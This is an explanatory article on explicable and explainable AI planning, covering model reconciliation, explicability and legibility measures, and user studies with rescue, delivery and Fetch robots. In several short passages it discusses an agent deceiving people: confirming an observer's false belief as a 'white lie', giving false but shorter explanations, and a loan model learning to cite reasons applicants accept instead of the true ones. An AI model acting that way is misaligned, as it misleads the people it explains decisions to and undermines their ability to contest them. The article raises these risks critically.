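# Explicable and explainable AI decisions: what people can follow unaided and what has to be explained

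## Two ways an AI decision can make sense to a person

An AI system's decisions can make sense to people in two ways. The system can choose what people already expect, so nobody needs an explanation, or it can choose what it calculates to be best and then explain the choice. The distinction comes from automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal. Planning researchers often illustrate it with a robot searching a damaged building.

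*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a robot working in a building damaged by a disaster. A human supervisor outside directs it using a map made before the disaster. The supervisor asks for a photograph of a particular spot and expects the robot to take a certain route based on the map, but rubble now blocks that route. Collapsed walls have also opened a way through that the map does not show. The robot knows the building's current layout. It can either take a route close to the expected one, which means clearing rubble from a passage, or take the shorter route through the new opening.

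The robot does roughly what anyone with the old map would expect when it takes the rubble route. On the shorter route, it seems to be heading for a wall, so it has to tell the supervisor that a passage has opened there and that the corridor they had in mind is closed. Once the supervisor has corrected the map, they can see that the shorter route is best.

The rubble route also leaves the supervisor with a map that lacks the new opening, which could matter to whoever goes in next. An explanation corrects the map, at least in the places that mattered to this plan. But according to Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, the robot has reason to hold some changes back, because the supervisor is running a whole operation and a report of every fallen wall would be too much information.

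Even the rubble route needs some explanation. The supervisor expected the robot to take a different corridor and will wonder why it didn't, so the robot still has to mention that the corridor is blocked. The example therefore shows a small explanation replacing a large one, and many real cases are probably similar.

### Models, plans and costs

The robot and the supervisor disagree because they have different beliefs about the same task. Planning researchers call such a set of beliefs a model. The *agent* is the AI system that makes the decision, whether or not it has a body. The *agent's model* is what it believes about the task: the facts at the start, the available actions, what each action requires, changes and costs, and the goal. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the goal. Its *cost* is the total cost of its actions, which might represent time,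 energy or risk. The *optimal* plan is the one with the lowest cost.

The supervisor has a model of the robot's task too. The *person's model of the agent* contains what the person believes about the agent's facts, actions, costs and goal, and the person's expectations follow from it. This model is easy to confuse with the person's view of their own job. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) separate the two in their book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* because an agent uses them for different purposes. If the robot knows what the supervisor is trying to do, it can assist or stay out of the way, and if it also knows what the supervisor thinks the robot is doing and can do, it can predict which of its actions will look strange.

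In symbols, let $M$ be the agent's model and $M_h$ the person's model of the agent. (The planning papers add a superscript $R$, for "robot", to both.) Write $\pi$ for a plan and $c_a$ for the cost of an action $a$. If the plan reaches the goal in model $M$, its cost is

$$C(\pi, M) = \sum_{a \in \pi} c_a$$

and if it does not reach the goal, its cost is infinite. Write $C^*_M$ for the lowest cost that any plan achieves in $M$. An agent's best plan $\pi^*$ puzzles the person when

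$$C(\pi^*, M) = C^*_M \quad \text{but} \quad C(\pi^*, M_h) > C^*_{M_h}$$

The plan is the best available under the agent's model of the situation, but the person judges it by their own model and thinks the agent could have done better.

The search robot is an extreme case. The supervisor's old map shows a solid wall where the new opening is, so the robot's best route is impossible in $M_h$. The route the supervisor expects is impossible in $M$ because a corridor is blocked. The rubble route is possible in both models but optimal in neither. It becomes optimal on the supervisor's map once the supervisor crosses out the blocked corridor, so one short remark is enough to justify it.

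In that example the models differ only over the layout of the building. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, also allow that the person may not know the agent's actual goal, or may be wrong about what its actions require and bring about. They start from the idea that if two parties share a model and reason equally well, the best plan needs no explaining, since each would have arrived at it alone. This is a strong condition because it assumes the person can find the optimal plan in their own model, which people often cannot do.

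The agent also has no direct access to $M_h$. It works from an estimate, which it may have learned from past interactions or assumed, as when the robot assumes that the supervisor believes the old map. The formal model, with its list of facts and action costs, is only the agent's way of recording what the person believes. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati say in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, the later, published version of their paper on the robot, that they are not claiming people think in this form. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, adds that the idea of bringing two models together does not depend on how anyone represents them.

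When $M$ and $M_h$ differ, the agent can give up some optimality to meet the person's expectations, or it can keep the optimal plan and correct those expectations. In *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, a presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Kambhampati says an agent should behave as people expect as far as it can and explain itself where it cannot. The definitions don't require this order of preference, and someone who cares more about the quality of the decision or the accuracy of the supervisor's model could reasonably reverse it.

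### When people want an explanation

On this account, an agent owes an explanation when it surprises someone, whether or not it has made a mistake. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a toddler who plays the best possible move in a chess game. The move baffles onlookers because it does not fit what they believe about toddlers, whereas a bad move would have needed no explanation.

Different people need different explanations of the same decision, and some need none. A doctor explains a diagnosis one way to a patient and another way to a colleague. People who have worked together for years explain little to each other, because each can already predict fairly well what the other will do. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that we also ask fewer questions of people we trust, even when they do something we can't explain.

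Sreedharan and colleagues argue that AI systems need to explain themselves because a person cannot contest a decision without knowing its grounds, and because exchanging explanations lets people correct a system that has misjudged what they want. Some people doubt this need, because recommendation systems make millions of choices a day and hardly any user asks why. They add that if machines come to reason better than people, a duty to explain might only slow down decisions that are right anyway. Sreedharan and colleagues also point to failures that would otherwise stay hidden. Facebook's software once asked users who had watched a video of a Black man whether they wanted to see more videos about primates. The question was offensive, but it exposed the error. If the software had instead added a few primate videos to those users' feeds without asking, few of them would have noticed.

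That last reply is also a reason not to rely on expected behaviour alone. People do not investigate behaviour that does not surprise them, so they may not notice when a system that acts as expected has a badly mistaken model of the world.

### Where the distinction came from

Explanation is the older of the two ideas. In the early 1970s researchers built MYCIN, a program that diagnosed bloodstream infections using rules written by people and could show which rules had led to a diagnosis. Other such programs, which came to be called expert systems, offered similar explanations. When planning researchers later took up the problem, they mostly had the planner justify its plan in terms of its own facts, actions and goals.

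Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues call this a "soliloquy". It can work for an engineer who is looking for a fault, knows the system well and is willing to think in its terms. It helps the supervisor much less. A flawless derivation of the new route from the robot's own map doesn't show where the supervisor's map is wrong, so the supervisor has to find the error unaided.

Explicable planning came out of a different line of work, on robots that share space with people. Planners for such robots already modelled the person, so that the robot could predict the person's actions and keep out of the way. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) also asked how the robot's behaviour looks to the person. The paper came from Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which has produced most of the later work on the distinction.

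Zhang and colleagues open with the example of a robot told to darken a room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the light bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving about, breaking the bulbs may be its most efficient plan, but a person who does not know about the trouble will find the choice bizarre. The researchers therefore had the robot weigh a plan's efficiency against how far it departs from what the person expects. Sometimes no plan is both efficient and expected, and then, they wrote, the robot needs to explain the situation.

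The light bulb example is slightly misleading, because most people want their bulbs intact and would object to broken ones even after hearing about the robot's difficulty. In a later paper, Chakraborti and colleagues treat serving a person's preferences and conforming to their expectations as separate problems. The search robot is a clearer example of a mismatch in expectations, since the supervisor has nothing against the new opening and just doesn't know it exists.

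The explaining half of the distinction took its present form in 2017. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues described both options, credited the earlier work with changing the plan, and developed the other option as *model reconciliation*, in which the agent corrects the person's model until the agent's plan is optimal in that model too. The paper with the search robot appeared later that year. Its planner considers both options at once and can choose a mixture, such as a slightly worse route with a shorter explanation.

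### Explicable, explainable and a principle with the same name

An *explicable* decision, in the planning sense, matches or comes close to what the person expects. Chakraborti and colleagues say it is called explicable because the person can explain it to themselves with the model they already have. An *explained* decision is one the person would not have expected, accompanied by information meant to make sense of it. Both terms describe a relation between a decision and a particular person. For example, the robot's shorter route is inexplicable to the supervisor but explicable to a firefighter who has just walked through the opening.

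The term "explainable" is used more loosely. Kambhampati (2019), in *Synthesizing Explainable Behavior for Human-AI Collaboration*, uses "explainable behavior" for both options, so a robot that does what people expect counts as explainable even though it explains nothing. In machine learning, "explainable AI" more often refers to explanations of single classifications, such as a picture with the decisive regions marked or a list of the factors that most influenced a loan decision. Some writers also apply it to interpretable models, whose decision rules are simple enough for a person to read directly. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a system is "explainable" unless they know which meaning is intended.

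"Explicability" is also a term in ethics. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), Floridi and Cowls compared published sets of principles for AI and found that most of their content fitted four principles long used in medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. They argued that AI needs a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for how it works). The other four depend on it, since people can hardly judge whether a system does good or harm, or decide what to delegate to it, without some understanding of what it does and someone to hold to account.

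European policy also uses the word, in the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. In its passage on the principle, which the online guide *Explicability* reproduces, the group asks for transparent processes and for openness about what a system can do and what it is for. It also asks that decisions be explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect, reasoning that nobody can properly contest a decision without that information. The group concedes that an explanation is not always possible. For these "black box" cases, it suggests other measures, including traceability (records that let someone reconstruct what happened) and outside audits.

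The ethical principle is much closer to explaining a decision than to making an expected one, and a system can be "explicable" in one sense but not the other. Suppose a bank's software turns down exactly the applicants everyone expected it to. Its decisions are explicable in the planning sense, even if nobody can say how the software works and nobody is accountable for it. The search robot on its shorter route can be explicable in only the ethical sense. Its operators may have published its planning method and taken full responsibility for it, but the supervisor with the old map will still wonder why it is driving toward a wall.

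## Explicable decisions: doing what the person expects

An agent that tries to act as a person expects needs to measure how close each possible plan comes to those expectations. Planning researchers build this measure from the set of plans the person would find normal for the task, which follows from $M_h$, and a distance between plans.

### The explicability score

Write $\Pi_h$ for the set of plans the person expects and $D(\pi, \pi')$ for the distance between two plans. The gap between a plan and the person's expectations is its distance from the nearest expected plan:

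$$IE(\pi, M_h) = \min_{\pi' \in \Pi_h} D(\pi, \pi')$$

In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues call this gap the inexplicability score. The explicability score $E(\pi, M_h)$ can be any quantity that rises as the gap shrinks, and the agent looks for

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_M} E(\pi, M_h)$$

where $\Pi_M$ contains only plans that work in the agent's own model. Only the nearest expected plan counts, so if the supervisor would find either of two corridors normal, the robot needs to match just one of them. Because of the restriction to $\Pi_M$, the search robot can't reach a perfect score and has to settle for the closest plan it can carry out.

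Usually the agent also has to watch its own costs. In this notation, Zhang and colleagues had it minimise

$$C(\pi, M) + \alpha \cdot IE(\pi, M_h)$$

where the weight $\alpha$ sets how much extra cost the agent will accept in order to look normal. At $\alpha = 0$ it ignores expectations altogether.

Explicability is a matter of degree because its score is based on a distance. It also varies with the observer, because both the expected plans and the distance may depend on $M_h$.

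Most planners in this literature take $\Pi_h$ to be the set of plans that are optimal in $M_h$. This fails for the toddler who plays the best possible chess move. If $M_h$ holds only the rules of chess and the aim of winning, that move counts as exactly what onlookers should expect, although it would plainly surprise them. The definition gives the right answer only if $\Pi_h$ contains clumsy moves. The person's model therefore has to include how well the agent reasons, as well as facts, actions, costs and a goal. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that most work leaves this out and assumes that people and agents are perfectly rational.

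The score also doesn't depend on whether the person is right. Suppose the robot and the supervisor both believe a corridor is sound when its ceiling is about to fall. The route through it is optimal in both models and therefore perfectly explicable, but it is a bad decision. If the robot knows about the ceiling and the supervisor doesn't, only the robot's own cost term counts against the route, and a large enough $\alpha$ will override that term.

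### Measuring the distance between plans

The simplest distance is extra cost: how much worse a plan looks, by the person's own reckoning, than the best plan in their model. Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, use an exponential version,

$$D(\pi, \pi') = e^{|C(\pi, M_h) - C(\pi', M_h)|}$$

and make the distance infinite when the plan fails in $M_h$. If every action costs 1, a plan with one needless step scores about 2.7 and a plan with five scores about 148, so a single long detour counts for far more than several small ones. By this measure the search robot's shorter route is infinitely far from anything the supervisor expects, while the rubble route is a finite distance away.

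Extra cost is easy to compute because all the optimal plans in $M_h$ are the same distance from any given plan, so the agent doesn't have to list them. But it is a crude measure because two plans that each waste three steps get the same score, even if the robot waits in one and turns in circles in the other.

Other distances compare what the plans contain. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, use three of them. The first looks at which actions the plans share. With $A(\pi)$ for the set of actions in a plan, it is

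$$D_A(\pi, \pi') = 1 - \frac{|A(\pi) \cap A(\pi')|}{|A(\pi) \cup A(\pi')|}$$

which is 0 when the plans use the same actions and 1 when they have none in common. It ignores order, and order can matter a great deal. A car that indicates left and then moves left performs the same actions as a car that moves left and then indicates, so $D_A$ is 0, though only the first car behaves as other drivers expect.

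The second distance compares causal links, where one action brings about a condition that the next action needs. The third compares the facts that hold after each step and counts each extra step in the longer plan as a complete mismatch. This measure does detect the late indicator, because the light is off during the lane change in one plan and on in the other.

### Searching with a known model of the person

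The most direct method works when the agent has $M_h$. In factories and households with settled routines, a designer can often write $M_h$ from the usual norms. For a simulated self-driving car, Kulkarni and colleagues asked 20 licensed drivers eight questions about how such a car should behave and built the majority answers into $M_h$.

The drivers also watched simulations of the car carrying out a total of 40 plans and marked each action as explicable or not. A plan's score was the share of its actions they marked as explicable. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict these scores from the three distances. Their best model, a random forest (an average over many decision trees), accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. A form of linear regression accounted for only 54%, so people probably do not just add up the differences between what they see and what they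 expected.

The planner uses this predictor to search for plans step by step in the agent's own model, always extending the partial plan with the best predicted score and dropping any plan that exceeds a cost limit. It can't stop at the first plan that reaches the goal, because each new action may raise or lower the score. Suppose a car turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. The first two actions make sense to other drivers but the third does not, so the plan's score drops at the end, and a plan that scored worse halfway through may end up scoring higher. The planner therefore keeps searching for better plans until it has exhausted the options within the limit.

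Ten people rated the planner's choices as more explicable than the most efficient plans on all 13 new driving problems. In six of these, the explicable plan tied with others for most efficient, but an ordinary planner has no reason to pick the one that looks normal. In the other seven, the explicable plan was less efficient.

The team also tested a real delivery robot on eight problems, with nine people judging. The most efficient plan was to carry a drink and an electronic device on the same tray. The explicable plan carried them separately, which took more trips and was less efficient in every problem. People again preferred the explicable plan, and they gave the lowest scores to plans in which the robot stacked cups on top of devices.

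As with the broken light bulbs, preferences make the result harder to interpret. People may have marked down the single tray because they didn't want coffee on their laptops. *Explicability? Legibility? Predictability?*, a survey of the field by Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, criticizes both this experiment and Zhang and colleagues' earlier one on the grounds that when researchers ask people to label what they expect, it is difficult to keep them from reporting what they would like. The driving questionnaire has the same problem, since it asked what the car "should" do.

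The drivers also disagreed with one another. Eleven of the twenty said no when asked whether the car should indicate each time it starts to drift from the centre of its lane. They were just as closely split over how strictly it should move over for a parked emergency vehicle. Kulkarni and colleagues left both questions out of $M_h$, which was reasonable for an experiment, but a car on the road has to do something in these situations and will surprise many observers either way. For this reason, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues doubt that a model learned from a crowd is much use with a particular person.

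### Learning from people's labels

Often nobody can write $M_h$ down. Zhang and colleagues got around this with a hypothesis about how people make sense of behaviour. On their account, an observer assigns each action to some task, such as collecting or storing, and is puzzled by any action that fits none. The agent then doesn't need a full model of what the person believes. It only has to predict the labels they would give. A plan's score is the share of its $N$ actions that receive at least one label:

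$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[L(a_i) \neq \emptyset]$$

Here $L(a_i)$ is the set of tasks the observer assigns to action $a_i$, and the bracket equals 1 if that set is not empty and 0 otherwise.

In the worked example, a rover has to put an item in a storage area and observe two locations. It picks up an item close to the storage area, so the observer expects it to store the item next. Instead, it drives off in another direction, which the observer didn't expect but can still read as a trip to one of the observation points. The rover then turns round and comes straight back without observing anything, and the observer leaves that step blank.

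Zhang and colleagues trained a conditional random field on a set of labelled plans. This is a statistical model that labels each item in a sequence while taking its neighbours into account. An agent can use the trained model to rank finished plans or to guide the search for new ones.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, with a fixed rule in place of human labellers. The rover had hidden extra places to visit, so it often wandered for no visible reason. The model's estimates were rough, generally between half and one and a half times the true score, but accurate enough to help the planner find plans with fewer puzzling steps. They report that those plans were about 10% longer, though their step counts for six trials show increases from almost nothing to 12%, with an average nearer 7%.

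The second test used a real robot arm that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones. The plan that took the least effort was therefore sometimes longer than one an onlooker could see. For example, the robot might leave a heavy block where it lay and move two light ones on top of it. The researchers labelled plans for 23 training problems by hand. They then chose eight new problems in which the least-effort plan was likely to look odd, and filmed the robot carrying out both that plan and the one their method produced.

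Thirteen people recruited on campus watched the videos, labelled the actions and rated each plan from 1 to 10 for how comprehensible it was. They found a purpose for 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% in the most efficient plans. The average ratings were 9.65 and 6.92, and both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The method clearly did what its designers intended, but the test suited it because it used problems where the most efficient plan was likely to puzzle people. The figures don't show how often a robot would run into such problems in ordinary work.

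### Changing the surroundings

Better planning can't help when the agent is unable to do anything the person expects. In the 2020 paper, Kulkarni and colleagues describe a robot waiter that carries dishes from a kitchen to two booths. Customers expect it to pass between two tables, but it can't get through and has to go around. If the owner puts up two barriers, customers can see that the gap is closed and expect the longer route, which the robot was already taking.

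Barriers cost money, so the method weighs three things: people's surprise, the price of the alterations and the robot's running costs. The owner pays for the alterations once, while the robot bears its costs on every trip. Surprise recurs too, but it fades as people get used to what they see. Kulkarni and colleagues model this with a number $\gamma$ below 1, so that the surprise from $T$ repetitions adds up to

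$$\frac{1 - \gamma^T}{1 - \gamma}$$

times the surprise of the first. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ten servings count as about 6.5 first-time surprises, and no number of servings ever counts as more than 10.

In the restaurant simulation, no barrier was worth adding for a single serving, but for ten servings the program chose both. Repetition can also make redesign less worthwhile. In a truck-loading task, the available alterations forced the driver to get out before anyone loaded or unloaded, which added steps to every delivery. Over 50 rounds the program made no alterations, because the extra work would have continued long after people stopped being surprised.

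The researchers also ran the method on three standard planning test domains, with 20 design problems in each. For a single round, the alterations cut average inexplicability by 85%, 59% and 29%, and raised the cost of the robot's plans by at most about 10%. The researchers calculated these figures using an assumed $M_h$, without human observers. In practice, many of the alterations would also mean telling people a rule, such as that the robot can't move diagonally in certain places, which is already a kind of explanation. A physical barrier does have an advantage over both planning methods, because everyone in the room can see it, whatever they believed beforehand.

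The method needs the running-cost term to rule out useless solutions, such as locking the robot in a cage, where it would behave exactly as everyone expects but never deliver anything.

### Legible and predictable behaviour

Two other terms are easy to confuse with "explicable". *Legible* behaviour reveals which goal the agent is pursuing. *Predictable* behaviour reveals which steps come next when the observer already knows the goal. The predictability of a partly completed plan depends on how many ways of finishing it the observer can see:

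$$P(\bar{\pi}, M_h) \propto \frac{1}{|\text{completions of } \bar{\pi} \text{ in } M_h|}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the part of the plan the agent has carried out so far. Legibility works in a similar way, except that it depends on how many goals still fit what the observer has seen.

Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot that moves from cell to cell on a small grid and can't go backwards. In one version, several equally short routes lead to the goal. All of them are explicable, since an observer would find any of them normal. One opening move leaves a single way to finish, so that route is also predictable. The other routes aren't predictable, because they begin with a move that leaves two ways to finish and the observer can't tell which one the robot will take.

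A plan can also be inexplicable but predictable. If the robot has an arm that sticks out and might hit a wall, it takes a detour instead of the straight path to the goal. An observer who hasn't thought about the arm finds the detour inexplicable, but once the robot is on it there is only one way to finish, so the rest of the trip is predictable. This can happen only after the robot has set off. Before then, the observer has only expectations to go on, so a plan is predictable only if the observer expects it.

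The grid that illustrates legibility has three possible goals. A legible route turns early towards one of them, while an illegible route could still lead to any of the three after its first few moves. Which property matters most depends on what the person is doing. Someone who is only watching may be content with behaviour that makes sense, but someone working alongside the robot has to plan around it. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues cite research in which legible motion served people working with a robot better than predictable motion.

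They also argue that Zhang and colleagues' labelling method conflates explicability with predictability. A person may be able to say what each step is for without having expected the plan. For example, someone watching a robot take a strange corridor to the right room could label every step "going to the room" and still wonder why it went that way. Similarly, the observer of Zhang and colleagues' rover did not expect its drive towards the observation point but could label it.

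The block study is a partial defence, since plans with more labelled steps also got higher overall ratings. But participants rated how comprehensible a plan was, which is not quite the same as how expected it was. The only label was also "building tower", so participants were in effect judging whether each step helped build the tower. In a task as simple as stacking blocks, the helpful steps are mostly the expected ones, but that may not be true in a building with many corridors.

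### A single account of the three measures

Explicability assumes that the person has one model of the agent, which may be wrong, whereas legibility assumes that they are considering several models, one of which is right. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) brings the measures together by treating the person as someone who revises their beliefs in light of evidence.

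The observer starts with several possible models of the agent and some degree of belief in each. One of them, $M_0$, stands for "I don't know what this thing is doing". Under $M_0$ the agent might do anything, and every course of action is equally likely. As the observer watches a sequence of actions $\tau$, belief moves towards the models that make those actions likely. The explicability of the behaviour is the belief that remains with the ordinary models:

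$$E(\tau) \propto \sum_{M_i \neq M_0} P(M_i \mid \tau)$$

Behaviour is inexplicable when it leads the observer to believe $M_0$. Legibility is the observer's belief in models that have the agent's true goal, and predictability is the probability the observer gives to the agent's actual next behaviour.

The earlier distance score is a special case. Suppose the observer considers only $M_h$ and $M_0$, and thinks that an agent with model $M_h$ usually, but not always, picks lower-cost plans. A common model makes the probability of a plan proportional to $e^{-\beta (C(\tau, M_h) - C^*_{M_h})}$, where a larger $\beta$ means the observer expects fewer suboptimal choices. Explicability then falls as the plan's extra cost rises. If the observer expects no suboptimal choices, any plan that is suboptimal in $M_h$ is inexplicable.

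In this account, the models the observer considers don't have to include the agent's true model. An agent can therefore score well by confirming the observer's mistaken belief, which Sreedharan and colleagues suggest could be seen as a white lie.

The account also makes predictions that the distance score does not, and the researchers tested three of them online with pictures of an office robot. The first was that a roundabout route should surprise people more when the robot has passed up more good alternatives, even if the route isn't any longer. Twenty-two people rated the route on two maps from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising), giving it an average of 8.2 on the map with more alternatives and 7.6 on the other. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and its p-value of 0.04 only just meets the usual standard for significance.

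The second prediction is that people will be no more surprised by a route that fits two possible goals than by one that fits a single goal. Two groups of about 30 people gave average ratings of 2.2 and 1.9 on a seven-point scale, and the difference was not significant. This is weak support, because a comparison of groups that small could easily miss a modest effect.

The third test gave the clearest result. Older formulas for legibility can favour an exaggerated detour if it rules out the other goals. In this study the robot was fetching either coffee or mail, and one route went so far to the side that the robot could no longer reach the mail. According to the older formulas, observers should have concluded that it was fetching coffee. But the researchers had told participants that the robot might have other tasks, and had added a plant and a bin to the picture. Of the 30 people who saw the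 detour, 27 decided that the robot was fetching neither coffee nor mail. Of the 31 who saw an ordinary route to the coffee, 28 named the goal correctly. The detour might still work where people are certain that coffee and mail are the only possible goals, but people in most workplaces can't be certain of that.

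## Explanations: changing what the person expects

In model reconciliation, the agent keeps its best plan and gives the person a set of corrections $\mathcal{E}$, which turn $M_h$ into an updated model $\widehat{M}_h$. Chakraborti and colleagues call the explanation *complete* if the agent's optimal plan $\pi^*$ is optimal in the updated model too:

$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}_h) = C^*_{\widehat{M}_h} \quad \text{where} \quad \widehat{M}_h = M_h + \mathcal{E}$$

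Each correction must agree with the agent's own model. A complete explanation always exists, because the agent can list every difference between the two models and make them identical.

Under the definition, an explanation must do more than prove that the plan works. If the search robot mentioned only the new opening and not the blocked corridor, its supervisor might still think the corridor was better.

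### A worked example

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the idea with Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. Before it moves, it has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso, or it may topple over. Its best plan for carrying a block to another place is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the risk of toppling expects the same plan without the tuck, so the tuck looks like a wasted step.

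The two models differ in three ways:

- A: moving requires a tucked arm.
- B: moving requires a lowered torso.
- C: tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The robot can also lower its torso without tucking its arm, by crouching. If every action costs 1, the eight possible sets of corrections have these effects:

| Corrections given | Best plan in the updated model | Is the robot's plan optimal there? |
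|---|---|---|
| none | pick up, move, put down | no, it has an extra step |
| A | pick up, tuck, move, put down | yes |
| B | pick up, crouch, move, put down | no, it fails |
| C | pick up, move, put down | no, it has an extra step |
| A, B | pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | no, it fails |
| A, C | pick up, tuck, move, put down | yes |
| B, C | pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | yes, in a tie |
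| A, B, C | pick up, tuck, move, put down | yes |

Correction A is enough by itself unless the person later reads in the manual that moving also requires a lowered torso. They would then think the robot must tuck and crouch separately, and the plan that had made sense would look impossible. Chakraborti and colleagues propose giving B and C together, because the plan then stays optimal whatever else the person learns about the robot. A and C together would also work, and might be the better choice, because a person who knows only B and C could still ask why the robot didn't just crouch.

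### Four kinds of explanation

The literature compares four ways of choosing the corrections:

- A *model patch* explanation lists every difference between the models.
- A *plan patch* explanation lists the differences that affect actions in the agent's plan. It may include facts the person doesn't need and leave out the error that makes a rival plan look better.
- A *minimally complete* explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal for the person.
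- A *minimally monotonic* explanation is the smallest set that keeps the plan optimal even if the person later learns about the remaining differences.

For Fetch, the model patch and the plan patch both contain all three corrections, A, B and C. The minimally complete explanation consists of A alone, and one minimally monotonic explanation consists of B and C.

To find a minimally complete explanation, the planner writes each model as a list of small statements, such as "moving requires a tucked arm". It starts with the person's list and changes statements to match its own list, trying single corrections before pairs and pairs before sets of three. For each resulting model, it works out the best plan and checks whether its own plan is as good. The first set of corrections that passes this check is therefore the smallest. With $k$ differences between the lists, there are up to $2^k$ models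 to check, and each check means solving a planning problem. The planner can save time by first trying corrections to actions in its own plan or in the best rival plan, since other corrections can't improve its plan relative to that rival.

The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction: the planner starts with its own model and puts the person's errors back in. It looks for the largest set of errors it can leave uncorrected without the plan ever becoming suboptimal. The explanation corrects the remaining errors.

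Chakraborti and colleagues tried these searches on standard planning problems after deleting random parts of the person's model. In block-stacking problems with ten differences, two or three corrections made the plan optimal in that model, and three to five ensured it would stay optimal. In delivery problems with five differences, even the minimally complete explanations needed four or five corrections, so the search spared the listener at most one. The search can also be slow. In one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. A faster version replaces the test for optimality with simpler ones, such as whether every action in the plan contributes something. In two delivery problems, it returned three corrections where a complete explanation needed five.

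The number of corrections is also only a rough measure of an explanation's quality. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* notes that a plan may have several minimal explanations and people value some more than others, even when the theory treats them as equivalent. The search can account for these preferences if someone assigns a weight to each correction.

### How people explain plans

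In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues tested whether people explain plans by correcting the other person's model. Participants played the robot. They saw the true map of a building with a route marked on it, along with a teammate's faulty map. They marked changes on the teammate's map to show that the route worked and was the best available. Each participant did this for 12 routes.

Twelve people received only these instructions, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. The researchers conclude that people prefer minimal explanations when communication is limited. But these ten were told to be brief, so their answers show that people can find a minimal set of differences on a small map, and are weaker evidence of what people would choose unprompted. The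 other twelve had no time limit and few differences to mark, so being thorough took little effort.

Participants mostly agreed that corrections to the map were necessary. They were less sure that corrections were sufficient, and many added written notes. Some compared the route with a specific alternative or worked out the costs of both. Others left out facts that the teammate could infer by watching. For example, a teammate who thought a corridor was blocked can see that it is clear when the robot drives through it.

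The researchers also had 27 people play the supervisor in a game. Players saw a possibly outdated map and the robot's route, and had to decide whether the route was the best available or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 points if they chose to see an explanation. When the route was the best available, the game randomly showed a model patch, a plan patch or a minimally complete explanation.

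Players who asked for an explanation usually reached the right conclusion, whichever kind they saw. On some maps the plan patch proved only that the route worked, and players generally recognised this. The full list of differences did not obviously make players more accurate, which favours short explanations. However, the 27 players were spread over 12 maps and three kinds of explanation, so there were few answers for each comparison.

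### What an explanation owes its receiver

An explanation is useful only if the person can follow it. Sreedharan and colleagues ask that it use terms the person understands, require no more reasoning than they can manage, and suit their level of knowledge. It should also be *faithful*, meaning it gives the considerations on which the decision depended. Sreedharan and colleagues call this soundness and hold that the decision should change if the stated reason no longer holds. If a bank refuses a loan because the applicant has no collateral, it should reverse the decision when the applicant produces some.

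Model reconciliation meets part of this standard, because its corrections depend on what the listener believes and are true in the agent's model. But a true correction can make a plan look optimal without passing the loan test. For example, Fetch's one-line explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If the robot could move with its arm out, it would still need to lower its torso, and tucking the arm would be one of two equally efficient ways to do that, so the plan might not change.

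A minimal explanation also deliberately leaves some of the person's errors uncorrected. Chakraborti and colleagues compare this to schools that teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. The comparison is fair when the remaining errors don't affect the person's other decisions. But a rescue supervisor may send someone else down a corridor that the robot's explanation left out.

Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a planner could generate explanations it knows to be false if corrections were not required to be true. Dropping that requirement can never make the shortest explanation longer and may make it shorter, so an agent that aims only to be brief and convincing would sometimes do better by lying.

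Training a system to give the explanations people like best is a slippery slope, according to Sreedharan and colleagues, because people can be satisfied with a misleading explanation that tells them what they want to hear. They imagine a company using GPT-3, an early large language model, to produce the explanations that European data protection rules require. Suppose a bank did this and trained the model to write reasons that applicants accept without complaint. Applicants might accept "your income is irregular" more readily than "you live in the wrong area", so the model would learn to cite irregular income whether or not it had affected the decision. An applicant could spend a year steadying their income and then be refused again.

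### When the agent doesn't know what the person believes

The search for corrections starts from $M_h$, which the 2017 paper assumes the agent knows. In practice the agent may know most of the person's beliefs and be unsure about a few. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a search robot that is unsure about four of its supervisor's beliefs, which leaves 16 possible versions of $M_h$. The robot can look for one set of corrections that makes its plan optimal in all 16.

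The robot can check two versions of the supervisor's model instead of checking every possible model separately. It builds the most permissive version, in which every uncertain point makes the task easier, and the most restrictive version, in which every uncertain point makes it harder. If the plan works in the restrictive model, it works in all of them. If no other plan beats it in the permissive model, none beats it in any of them.

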